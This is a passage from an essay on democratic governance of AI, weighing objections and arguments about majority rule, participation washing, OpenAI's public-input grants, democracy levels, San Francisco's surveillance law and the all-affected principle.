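Himmelreich's final objection is that democracy is the wrong remedy. People call for democratic control because AI has treated some groups unjustly, for instance in hiring. But a democratic procedure gives everyone a vote without restricting what they vote for, so a majority can vote for something unjust. In a passage that Maas and Moreno Inglés quote, he concludes that democracy is "not well-equipped" to deal with injustice and oppression.

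Self-driving cars show how a majority vote can harm a minority. A human driver who swerves in a panic may hit anyone. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that if manufacturers program cars to protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians, the risk to pedestrians becomes a fixed part of the transport system. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's adults usually travel by car and 30 per cent usually walk. If everyone votes for their own safety, the majority will put the extra risk on pedestrians, even if the votes are counted fairly.

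Himmelreich thinks dealing with injustice takes more than a procedure. *AI and Structural Injustice*, by Himmelreich and Lim, combines social scientists' explanations of how institutions produce inequality with a theory of justice for evaluating the results, and a vote on the cars would provide neither.

Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a process which effectively represents oppressed groups is likely to help solve such problems. But by "effective" they mean partly that decision-makers give these groups' views due weight. A process that does this can be expected to help the groups, but Himmelreich is worried about real processes that fall short of it. Wielinga and Buijsman also accept that there may be better ways to prevent discrimination, and prefer to base their case on how people should relate to one another.

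There is stronger historical evidence that political power helps. The economists Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found that after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended literacy tests for voters in the American South, state governments directed more money to counties with larger Black populations. Black voters were a minority in all of these states, but politicians now had a reason to want their votes. Because the finding concerns binding votes, it is weaker support for panels that only advise. It does show that a procedure can reduce injustice without guaranteeing justice, and Himmelreich would have to rule out that possibility to show that democratic control is no remedy at all.

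Lin replies that Himmelreich's objection relies mainly on views that reduce democracy to elections or to adding up preferences. Such views describe procedures and provide no account of what is just. Lin agrees that majority rule can push minorities aside, but thinks the objection is weaker against mini-publics, whose members have to listen to one another before reaching a view. Lin cites research suggesting that moderators can reduce the influence of the more powerful members, and that discussion can help people overcome their own biases. In the car example, a driver might reconsider after spending three days with people who walk to work.

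The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Maas and Moreno Inglés report that Himmelreich endorses a deliberative approach to governing AI and denies only that more participation is always better. If they are right, he could accept much of what Lin says about mini-publics and still prefer to put the effort into reforming public administration.

A majority can still outvote a minority after deliberation, however, because panels usually vote if members disagree at the end. A small minority may also have no one on the panel. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a randomly chosen panel of 18 has about an 83 per cent chance of including none of its members (0.99 to the power of 18). With 100 seats, the chance is still about 37 per cent.

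Organisers can reserve seats for such groups, and Young argues that democracies should ensure that oppressed groups are systematically represented. Reserved seats make it more likely that someone will explain how a decision affects these groups. But people no longer all have the same chance of selection, and someone has to decide which groups qualify. If only one of 18 seats is reserved, the other members can also easily outvote the person who holds it.

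Lin's reply also partly answers the objection from cost, since a panel needs only a few people and can afford to pay them. It does less to address moral oversights. Expert witnesses can tell a panel about problems its members would never have noticed, but only within the subject the organisers have chosen. A panel on how chatbots should talk to children would not have found the fault in the hospital algorithm, however well it deliberated. Lin raises this difficulty when asking who should set a mini-public's questions and at what stage of a system's development it should meet.

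### One majority's values for everyone

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley extends the worry about majorities by distinguishing two ideas of democracy. "Pluralist" democracy lets people with very different values share control over how they are governed without forcing one another to live alike. "Homogenizing" democracy assumes that a good majority has the right values, and organises society around them. Masley thinks some calls for democratic AI are homogenizing. He still supports democratic deliberation about AI and thinks it urgent, because AI could concentrate power and make dangerous weapons easier to build.

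His main example is a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on every building project. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. Most voters think the mosque would teach a false religion, so they will probably refuse.

In a democracy limited by rights, the vote would not settle the matter. American towns, for example, must respect the constitutional right to religious freedom, and a federal law passed in 2000 forbids them to use planning rules to discriminate against religious buildings. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* sets a similar limit. It argues that AI systems should accommodate reasonable moral disagreement, but it counts moral views as reasonable only if they are compatible with individual rights and tolerance. Masley's mosque example is thus an objection to unlimited majority rule, which few defenders of democratic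 control propose, rather than to democracy in general.

But rights are less secure when a majority can easily change them. The Swiss constitution protects religious freedom, but in 2009 about 57.5 per cent of voters approved an amendment that banned new minarets. A country that wanted to protect minorities from majority decisions about AI would need rights that are harder to change than Switzerland's, and courts willing to enforce them.

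Masley then turns from mosques to data centres. About a quarter of Americans report using chatbots every day, though opponents of data centres often say that nobody is asking for them. He asks whether a product should be allowed to exist if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest don't care. In a democracy limited by rights, most people hating a product is a poor reason to ban it, particularly if people use it to read and write. A town's refusal to host a data centre is different because nobody has a right to one nearby, residents may have real concerns about noise or electricity, and people in the town can still use chatbots that run elsewhere.

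Masley suspects that many complaints about data centres are an excuse to control people whose use of AI the complainers dislike. As far as he can tell, data centres are no worse for their neighbours than other industries. Requiring councils to publish evidence of harm before refusing permission would make it harder for them to act on mere dislike, while still letting residents prove that a particular site is harmful.

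He also criticises the idea that AI models should reflect what most people think. He believes this would make them much more conservative than most of the idea's supporters expect, and often wrong. He says that more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slave-holding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and that a model reflecting the median American's views would express uncertainty about evolution. That is a good argument against training a model to repeat popular beliefs. But a public that governs AI need not choose such a model. It could decide that chatbots should follow the historical and scientific evidence. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, which favoured principles that both opinion groups liked, produced a less biased model than the standard one.

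Some researchers who favour participation share Masley's suspicion of a single public view. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly 2024) reviews ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. It finds that the projects tended to assume, without saying so, that the aim was a set of abstract principles that a representative public agreed on. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps organised outside the technology companies.

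Sharing power also means sharing it with people whose views one dislikes, which can be hard, as an interview reproduced by Masley shows. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, describes an ethics board that Google set up after two years of preparation, with nine outside members and no legal power to block anything. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who had made remarks about gay and transgender people that many found offensive. Campaigners pressed the other members to resign, and the board collapsed within a week. According to Suleyman, Google's parent company then no longer wanted outside oversight.

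Masley would prefer communities with different outlooks to have their own powerful models. This could work for chatbots that people choose for themselves, if small communities could afford to build or adapt them, but not for a welfare office, which will use the same fraud-detection model on every claimant in the town, Catholic or Muslim. The minority there has to live with a shared decision, so it needs a right to challenge that decision as well as a vote.

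## The claim that public participation is only for show

Many critics think public participation in AI is worth little because nobody has to answer when the public challenges a decision. They say citizens attend workshops and fill in surveys, and then the company or agency does what it had already planned. Some of these critics want the public to have much more power over AI. Sceptics about democratic control go further and conclude that participation will always be for show.

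### Participation washing and democracy washing

Participation washing means involving people in a project so that they seem to share control of it, while the organisers keep the power and may profit from the participants' work. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers against it, using examples from other fields. Development agencies have used the "participation" of local people to overcome resistance to the agencies' schemes. Some cities require workshops with residents before they approve a building project, but the experts who run the workshops may ignore what residents ask for.

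Sloane and colleagues also point out that people contribute to AI without knowing it. Someone who picks out traffic lights in a grid of photographs, to prove to a website that they are human, may be labelling data that a company uses to train its models. Sloane and colleagues want companies to treat this as work by asking for consent and offering payment. They contrast such work with long-term partnerships that benefit both sides, but doubt that profit-driven companies can manage these.

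Democracy washing is Lin's term for using the label "democratizing AI" so loosely that it blocks scrutiny. For example, in March 2026 OpenAI called "democratized access to AI" the best path forward, and contrasted it with AI whose benefits or control are concentrated in a few hands. The phrase suggests that wider access also spreads control. A company can use the label this way without consulting anyone, and it can also hold a sham consultation without mentioning democracy. Neither practice requires an intention to deceive.

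### One exercise from start to finish

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding which rules AI systems should follow. The programme shows how people can lose influence at each stage of a participation exercise, even when the organisers are open about what they are doing.

OpenAI supplied a list of questions, such as whether chatbots should give medical advice and whom an image generator should show when someone asks for "a CEO". Teams could also write their own. The grants covered only how models behave. OpenAI acknowledged that the public could also decide other matters, such as how to distribute AI's benefits, but it wanted questions whose answers it could test by comparing two versions of a model. That is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it meant that participants would not decide whether OpenAI should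 release its next model.

A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, and each team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company's account of the results, reports that most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to technology. Some teams also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A group can therefore lean towards the sponsor's view even if nobody chose its members for that reason.

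OpenAI left it to the teams to inform their participants. The teams had 14 weeks, from the announcement of the winners to the deadline for their reports, to build a process, recruit people, run the sessions and write up the results. Poorly informed participants tend to give vague answers, which a sponsor can easily set aside. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint about Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's experiment with principles written by the public. One of the participants' statements was "AI should be more convenient", which the post blames on too little explanation from the organisers.

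OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a representative group deliberates and then decides on an outcome. But it also said that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding", and that developing better methods mattered more than the participants' answers.

Nobody at OpenAI had to act on the results, but the company did continue the work. It announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems, and in February 2025 it reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. This work produced the August 2025 survey, which led to changes in the Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for how its models behave). Higher-ranked rules in the Model Spec override lower-ranked ones, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt the public's proposed changes to the higher-ranked rules.

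OpenAI made it fairly easy for outsiders to check what the public said. The grant teams had to publish their reports and make their code freely available, and in 2025 the company released the survey data. Anyone can compare the public's answers with the later rules. It is harder to tell whether the answers caused a change, because OpenAI's internal review also considered changes already under way.

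In its original call, OpenAI named participation washing as a danger and described the programme as a complement to government regulation. It promised experiments and paid for them, so it kept its word. The programme would become an example of participation washing if someone cited it as proof that the public helps to govern OpenAI.

### Democracy without the politics

In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell objects to both the terms of such schemes and the idea of democracy behind them. He says OpenAI's call raised questions that AI companies find a nuisance, such as how a chatbot should present disputed views, but avoided matters central to profit, such as who decides when to release a new version and who gets the money.

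Farrell argues that people in real democracies struggle over power and resources, and that we can hope at most for democracy to keep the struggle peaceful and make the results somewhat fairer. OpenAI instead wanted a representative group to exchange views politely. Farrell adds in *There's a model for democratizing AI* that the strongest supporters of deliberation tend to be unenthusiastic about the role of groups and parties.

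Farrell borrows an explanation from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. On one view of representation, an assembly represents a people by resembling it, as a map resembles a landscape. Such an assembly can provide information about what the public thinks. But the public has not authorised it to decide anything, and it does not have to answer to the public afterwards. If a panel on chatbots reached a conclusion most people hated, the public could not vote its members out, because the panel would already have dissolved.

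Farrell suggests that this view appeals to engineers, who often make simplified models of complicated things. It may also appeal to executives who want someone else to settle controversies that bring in no money. He admits these explanations are speculative, and thinks many people who work on democratic AI are sincere.

The argument doesn't show that a panel chosen by lot can only provide information. Trial jurors are also chosen by lot, disband after the trial and don't answer to voters, but the law requires the court to act on their verdict. A legislature could give a panel on AI a similar power. Farrell's point about groups is harder to answer. When a company ignores a panel's advice, the panel has already disbanded and can't protest, whereas a trade union can strike and a party can campaign at the next election.

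The Effective Altruism Forum post is blunter, saying that the grant programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good". The post notes that OpenAI kept all the power and that the experiments were not connected to its decisions about releasing models. It also accuses OpenAI of asking how AI could improve democracy, rather than how to develop AI democratically. That accusation is only half right, because the call did ask for ways to set rules for AI, although it also encouraged teams to use AI in the process, and nearly all of them did.

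The comparison with market research is partly right, because OpenAI learned what people wanted and remained free to respond as it liked. But companies usually keep their market research private, and OpenAI required the teams to publish their research. Some teams also worked on problems of little commercial interest, such as finding rules that opposing groups could both accept. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that had the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The programme gave the public no power, but it funded methods that can be used by anyone who intends to share power.

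### What happens inside companies

Few companies publish as much about their efforts as OpenAI did, so researchers have asked employees about them. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked in commercial AI labs, from start-ups to large companies, and three were outside experts. The interviewees liked the idea of public participation, but few could describe their own company doing it. They most often mentioned asking outsiders for feedback on a product, and these outsiders were generally specialists rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues conclude that the labs' efforts are piecemeal and give participants no power over decisions.

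The interviewees described several obstacles to participation. It takes time and money, and often no team is clearly responsible for it. Staff worried about exploiting people from marginalised groups. Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, since doing so might help competitors or bring bad publicity. General-purpose models made participation harder because organisers couldn't tell people what the system was for. One interviewee recalled a general discussion of AI's benefits and harms that lacked focus and that the company found of little use.

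Someone at a large company remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is an unusually clear sign that the participation was for show, because the company would accept only one answer.

Twelve interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and not every major lab took part. Many of the interviewees already had an interest in participation, so they probably knew more about it than their colleagues, and the labs as a whole may do even less than the interviewees described. But some interviewees may not have mentioned confidential projects. All the interviews took place before OpenAI announced its grants.

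A larger and newer study, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh 2025), found much the same. It surveyed 130 people who develop AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent, about five people, had involved the public in developing it. Companies mostly brought in outsiders after a product's purpose was fixed, to test prototypes or check that the product was easy to use. None of the ten interviewees said that users or other affected people had helped to choose a system's objective.

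Kallina and colleagues also read advice on responsible AI published by 29 organisations, including governments and charities. Of these, 26 recommended involving outsiders partly to redistribute power. Only 11 per cent of the developers gave a comparable reason for doing so, and most talked about customers' needs. The researchers recruited most of the developers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so the results are weak evidence about the largest AI labs.

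Much of what these developers described was ordinary product testing. A company that tests a product isn't necessarily pretending to share power, but testing becomes participation washing when the company presents it as public control. *Power to the People?* recounts that large American corporations adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology more cheaply. Customers benefited, but the practice was very unlikely to empower participants.

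The profit motive can't be the whole explanation, because university researchers also tend to keep decisions for themselves. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles in which most projects did not let participants influence the main objectives. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes how other researchers placed academic projects on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation". Arnstein devised the ladder for town planning in 1969. It runs from manipulation at the bottom through consultation to citizen control at the top. Most of the projects only informed or consulted people.

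*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents a more encouraging collection of 131 participatory AI projects. People most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in building the model. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so the collection shows that such projects exist but not how many other exercises were only for show. Sloane and colleagues had proposed a database of failures, including failures of participation, which would help fill that gap.

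### Measuring how much power has moved

Calling a participation exercise "genuine" or "cosmetic" hides differences of degree. *Democratic AI is Possible*, which Aviv Ovadya and co-authors presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, sets out six "democracy levels" that measure how much power over a given kind of decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They are inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the car in stages. The table applies the democracy levels to a company that has to set rules for when its AI may try to persuade people.

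| Level | What the public's role is |
|---|---|
| L0 | None. The company writes the rules alone. |
| L1 | The public advises. The company decides when to ask and what to ask, and interprets the answers as it wishes. |
| L2 | The public writes complete rules. They take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria it set beforehand. |
| L3 | The public's rules bind the company, if they are feasible and within the agreed subject. |
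| L4 | Certain events, such as plans to release a more persuasive model, automatically start a binding process. |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes, and they check one another. |

The move from L1 to L2 matters because a company that rejects the public's rules must then reject them openly, through a procedure it has already announced. L4 matters because, without it, a company that promises to obey every answer can still avoid trouble by never asking the public an awkward question.

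Ovadya and co-authors place Collective Constitutional AI "arguably" at L1. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released, but it was free not to. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them. A binding commitment to adopt them would have raised it to L3. The participants could have done the same things at all three levels.

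Meta's Community Forums are also at L1, because they only inform the company's decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms, is at L4 when it rules on a particular post, because Meta has committed to carrying out those rulings. Its broader policy recommendations are only advice. OpenAI's grant programme and its 2025 survey are at L1 at most by these definitions, because the company decided afterwards which suggestions to accept.

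A decision can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta, for example, gave its Oversight Board real power but did not design it to represent the public. The framework therefore assesses qualities such as representation, information and deliberation separately. The levels also apply to one kind of decision at a time. A company could let the public make binding decisions about how formally a chatbot speaks and still decide alone whether to release the model.

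Even a binding process can be for show if its conditions are impossible to meet. In 2009 Facebook promised to obey users' votes on its policies if at least 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on a set of changes, and 88 per cent of them opposed the changes. Facebook had about a billion users by then, so a binding result would have needed some 300 million votes. The company went ahead with the changes, one of which abolished user voting.

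### Advisory does not mean cosmetic

Most of the participation exercises that researchers have examined were advisory, but this doesn't mean participation has to be. Organisations that hold power have mostly chosen terms that let them keep it. Several European parliaments began as bodies that advised a monarch and later gained powers beyond advising.

Public advice is for show only when the decision would have been the same whatever people had said. Suppose a company adopts 12 of a panel's 20 recommendations, but had already planned to do 11 of those things. The panel changed one decision. Another company might adopt only three of its panel's 20 recommendations, all of which it would otherwise have rejected. The second panel had more influence, but outsiders can't tell that unless they know what each company intended beforehand. OpenAI's finding that people agreed with its Model Spec about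 80 per cent of the time is not evidence that they influenced it, because OpenAI had written those rules before asking them.

Governments have responded very differently to advice from citizens' assemblies on other subjects. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended that parliament replace the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. The government did not have to follow this advice, but it held a referendum in 2018, and 66 per cent voted to remove the ban. In France, President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter". He then rejected some, his government weakened others, and the members later gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had dealt with their work. The Irish assembly was not the only cause of the change there, since campaigners had worked for it for decades. This is partly Farrell's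 point, because organised groups were there to keep up the pressure after the assembly finished.

Defenders of participation also make a mistake when they present advisory exercises as democratic control. Davies and Tennison (2025), in *The Participatory Turn*, describe the People's Panel on AI, which brought together 11 randomly selected British people alongside the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They argue that the panel demonstrated public input at the pace of AI governance, and it is fair evidence against the claim that consulting people takes too long. But nobody had to act on the panel's proposals, and Davies and Tennison say that such activities have remained "firmly on the margin". The British citizens' juries on explainability and Meta's forum also show that lay people can discuss AI sensibly, but none of these exercises shows the public getting its way when a powerful organisation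 wanted something else.

### San Francisco's surveillance law

San Francisco's Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance did give the public's representatives that kind of power. The city's elected Board of Supervisors passed it by eight votes to one in May 2019. It banned the police and other city departments from using facial recognition. Any department that wanted other surveillance technology had to write a policy for its use and get the Board's approval at a public meeting. Residents could sue if the city broke the rules.

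This comes close to L4 as defined in *Democratic AI is Possible*, because a department's wish to use a new technology automatically triggered a binding vote. The timing also met a condition in *The urban right to AI* that participation in cities should begin when officials commission or buy a system. People who take part after the objectives and data are fixed tend to feel that their participation is only for show.

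The residents who spoke at these meetings could still only give advice. The supervisors made the binding decisions, and residents could vote them out. San Francisco did not need a citizens' panel for this, which supports Himmelreich's view that democracies can often govern AI by improving institutions they already have.

Supervisors soon had to amend the law because its ban also covered city employees' iPhones, which unlock by recognising the owner's face. In 2020 the police used a business district's network of cameras to watch protests without the Board's approval. Three activists sued, and a trial court ruled for the city in 2022. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that, since the ban, the city's police had asked other forces at least five times to run facial recognition searches for them.

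In March 2024 the city's voters loosened the law themselves. About 54 per cent supported Proposition E, which the mayor, London Breed, had put on the ballot. Among other things, it let the police start using a new surveillance technology and wait up to a year before submitting a policy to the Board. By then officers may depend on the technology, which would make it harder for the supervisors to refuse approval.

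Voters made a binding decision about a surveillance law, which is a clear case of the public having power over technology, though someone who likes the original law may see the vote as a defeat for democratic control. The supervisors, the police, the mayor and privacy campaigners fought over the law in public meetings, in court and at the ballot box, which they would have had little reason to do if participation had been only for show. The result was untidy in the way Farrell says real democracy is.

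### What advice can be good for

Advice can be useful even when nobody has to follow it. Many organisations will fix a fault that participants point out if the repair costs little. Recommendations can also help people outside the exercise, but only if the organisers publish them. A journalist can then ask a company why it rejected what its own panel proposed, and a legislator can use the panel's words in drafting a law. This is one reason OpenAI's openness counts in its favour.

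There is also a case for starting with advisory exercises. *Democratic AI is Possible* warns that moving to higher levels too quickly can commit an organisation to a badly made decision. If a panel consists mostly of people who volunteered online and like AI more than the public does, its verdict should probably not be binding yet. Organisers can use advisory exercises to find and correct such problems. This argument justifies only a trial period, but a company could use it to put off sharing power indefinitely. A company that intends to share power could state in advance what a process must achieve before its results become binding.

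Consultation can also do harm by making other action seem less urgent. A legislator who hears that a company is already asking the public may see less need for a law, even if the company says its consultation is no substitute for one. Consultation can also raise participants' expectations. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that people who had taken part in a discussion were more likely to think the public could help guide how AI behaves. If the company then ignores what they said, they have been led to believe they had influence when they did not, and they may turn down the next invitation, even from a panel whose decisions are binding.

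## Arguments for democratic control, and the premises they need

A citizens' panel that can bind a company needs a justification too, because it takes a decision away from people who were free to make it. Wielinga and Buijsman complain that writers who want to democratise AI have put much more effort into how to do it than into why it should be done. The reasons they find in that work are mostly brief appeals to good results or to legitimacy. They add a relational justification, based on how people should relate to one another. A sceptic could deny premises in all of these arguments, and some of those premises are as doubtful as the sceptics' own.

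### Better results

Someone who supports public control for its results argues roughly like this:

1. Some ways of governing AI have better results than others, and we can tell which.
2. Public control has better results than the alternatives.
3. We should govern AI in whichever way has the best results.

It follows that the public should control AI.

Whether public control has better results is a question of fact. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a 2023 paper by Murphy and Taylor, who argue that letting workers take part in workplace decisions improves conditions, production and job satisfaction. But this may not carry over to public control of AI, because office workers choosing their own tools are not much like citizens regulating a laboratory.

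Steingrüber and Baum point out that a defender of public control might claim that it typically works better, or only that it would work better in a particular case. The narrower claim is much easier to prove. For example, a city could let a panel of claimants revise its fraud-detection model in half of its districts, then compare how many people each version wrongly accused. But even if the difference were large, we could not infer from it who should decide whether a new model contains too much knowledge about making viruses.

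Defenders also say that experts are biased against some groups, whereas people will not vote to disadvantage themselves. Steingrüber and Baum reply that a defender has to estimate the size of the experts' bias and show that the public does not share it. That would be hard to show if motorists would vote to put extra risk on pedestrians.

The argument also fails if somebody else would do the job better. In 1997 the British government handed control of interest rates to the Bank of England, partly because economists had found that countries with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation. If an expert agency would likewise prevent more AI accidents than a citizens' panel, anyone who wants public control only for its results should prefer the agency. Some philosophers accept this reasoning. Wielinga and Buijsman mention Holm, who argued in 2023 that the legitimacy of an algorithm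 that decides which patients to refer depends only on its accuracy and fairness.

Deciding what counts as a better result is also difficult. Wielinga and Buijsman list possible aims for AI governance, such as systems that improve lives, do not discriminate, make as much profit as possible and do little environmental damage. These aims conflict, so someone has to rank them before anyone can compare results. A defender of democratic control who says the public should do the ranking is no longer arguing from results alone.

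A more robust version of the argument relies on accountability instead of wisdom. Amartya Sen observed that famines do not happen in functioning democracies with a free press. He explained that rulers who have to face newspapers and elections have a strong reason to stop people starving, whether or not voters know anything about agriculture. Officials who could lose their jobs over an AI disaster would similarly have a reason to prevent one. But accountability works best for harms that voters can see and blame on someone. A famine is hard to hide, whereas a hospital algorithm can underestimate Black patients' needs for years without anybody noticing. The threat of losing the next election is also a weak deterrent when a disaster could be severe enough to prevent that election from happening.

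### Power over users

Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to order meat because its developers think eating meat is wrong. The assistant may work perfectly, and the developers may even be right about meat, but a user could still ask what gives them the right to impose their view. Steingrüber and Baum use this example in examining an argument from legitimacy, which has four main premises:

1. It is wrong to coerce people without an adequate justification.
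2. Developers can coerce people through the rules they give an AI system.
3. Developers cannot justify these rules by proving them correct, because reasonable people disagree about such matters and nobody can be certain who is right.
4. A democratic decision could justify the rules, and a decision by experts could not.

Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is a more pressing problem here than authority. Someone with authority can give others a duty to act, as a teacher can by setting homework. A self-driving car limited to a certain speed makes its passenger travel more slowly without ordering them to do anything.

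The developers of the shopping assistant coerce a user only if the user has no good alternative. A vegan supermarket does not coerce its customers by not selling meat, because they can go to another shop. The same is true of an assistant that people can easily replace or do without. But if the assistant became the normal way of buying food, its refusal to order meat would be a serious restriction. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a society could avoid much of the coercion by ensuring that several AI systems with different rules are always available. Competition law might therefore help users more than a vote would.

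Competition helps only people who choose which system to use, and many of those with the strongest complaints about AI have no such choice. A pedestrian does not choose the self-driving car heading towards them, and a rejected job applicant did not choose the employer's software.

Uncertainty about right and wrong is also a problem for the argument. If we are so unsure about morality that nobody can justify a rule about meat, it is unclear how we can be sure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that we may be more certain of some moral claims than of others. That seems right, since people who disagree completely about meat can agree that forcing a diet on someone needs a good reason.

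The claim that experts could not justify their rules is more doubtful, because philosophers have worked out ways to act under moral uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Developers would weight each moral view by how likely it is to be true, score each option on each view, and pick the option with the highest weighted total.

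Suppose the developers are 80 per cent confident that eating meat is fine, in which case ordering it scores 2, and 20 per cent confident that it is seriously wrong, in which case ordering it scores −10. Refusing scores 0 either way. The expected score for ordering is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so the assistant should refuse, even though its developers think meat is probably fine.

A user could reasonably ask who chose the 80 per cent and the −10. With a score of −5 instead of −10, the total would be 0.6 and the assistant would order the meat. The method usefully makes the developers' reasoning consistent and open to inspection, but people who disagree about meat will also disagree about the numbers.

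Democratic decisions have a similar problem, because a fair vote treats everyone as free and equal, and some of the people it binds may not accept that everyone should be equal. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, since a procedure meant to justify other rules needs justification itself. They add that if a public with deep moral disagreements adopted only the rules everyone accepts, it might have too few to regulate AI effectively. Any further rules would again impose some people's values on others.

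Defenders can avoid the shortage of rules by not requiring unanimity, which hardly any democracy requires. The bootstrapping problem is harder to solve, but it affects every way of deciding. Giving developers the last word also assumes that their moral opinions should count for more than users' opinions, an assumption many users reject.

### Everyone affected

If power over people needs their authorisation, we have to know which people. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate this difficulty with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This improves the climate in some countries and worsens storms in others, but hardly anyone outside Texas has any legal way to influence his decision. A company that trains a dangerous AI system would expose people in other countries to risk in much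 the same way.

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. A Roman maxim in Justinian's law code expresses a similar idea: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best general rule about whom to include, but noticed that it had strange consequences. A Latin American friend of his had suggested, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

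Robert Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts consequences of this kind. He prefers to include everyone whose interests a decision might affect. He criticises the common view that a people exists before democracy begins, and that democracy is only its way of making decisions. On that view, who belongs to the people is not a democratic question, so nobody could have called it undemocratic to deny women or the working class the vote, which he thinks is absurd.

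He then argues that the principle has to cover any possible decision on any possible agenda. A company deciding whether to offer its translation software in Quechua, for example, may take work from human translators in Peru if it says yes and leave them unaffected if it says no. We have to settle whether they get a say before we know the answer. We also have to consider options that aren't on the agenda, because whoever set it may have left out some that would have affected other people. Once we count every option that could have come up, nearly everyone in the world is possibly affected by nearly every decision. Goodin concludes that ideally everyone would vote on everything in one global democracy, although he accepts that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about strangers.

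Goodin thinks that including too many voters does no harm, because if people vote according to their interests, those with no stake in a question will vote at random and not affect the result. But random votes can change the result of a close or small contest. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people, who vote 600 to 400 in favour. If a million unaffected people also vote, but at random, their votes will typically favour one side by several hundred, which is more than the affected people's majority of 200. The 400 would get their way about 42 per cent of the time. A worldwide vote on software for a small language community would be decided largely by chance unless most of the world abstained.

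*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of deciding where one democratic community ends and another begins. It also questions whether the principle supports equal votes. If people get a say because a decision affects their interests, those it affects more should presumably get more of a say. Fung and Gray report that some theorists welcome this conclusion. It would give benefit claimants more say in a dispute over fraud detection, but it would also give the founders of an AI company more say in a vote on banning their product, since few people have more to lose.

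Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, limits the principle to decisions that "significantly affect my life". This would leave most people out of most decisions, though someone has to judge what is significant. Fung and Gray also describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire". When a decision harms people's important interests and they have no way to influence it, that is a reason to investigate, and the remedy might be a legal right or a treaty instead of a vote.

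AI gives us good reason to prefer the modest use. A few decisions, such as whether to train a system that could cause a disaster in any country, affect almost everyone, and no national electorate can represent all of them. But this doesn't mean that everyone on earth should have a say in all AI policy, because how Rotterdam checks benefit claims hardly affects anyone in Lima.

### Being heard

Wielinga and Buijsman offer two relational arguments, and start with research on how people judge procedures. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people often care about how an authority reached a decision as well as whether they won. In particular, people want "voice", a chance to be heard, and "benevolence", meaning that the decision-maker is willing to consider their needs and shows it. A judge who listens to a defendant also shows the defendant that their opinion counts. The argument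 then runs as follows:

1. A just procedure gives people a hearing and takes their needs seriously, whatever it decides.
2. Organisations increasingly use AI in procedures that decide things about people.
3. They can give people a proper hearing only by including them systematically in developing and using these systems.

Their most relevant evidence about algorithms comes from a laboratory experiment by Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), reported in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*. The 71 participants were split into 23 groups of two to seven, and each group had to divide snacks and drinks worth one to five dollars each, which they could keep. Participants scored the items by how much they wanted them, and an algorithm calculated a division that was fair by certain mathematical standards.

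The participants rated the fairness of the result three times, on a seven-point scale. They first rated it after seeing who got what. They rated it again after the researchers explained the algorithm's rules and showed everyone's scores in a table. Finally, each participant could try other divisions on a screen, and the group discussed them and could change the result before everyone gave a third rating.

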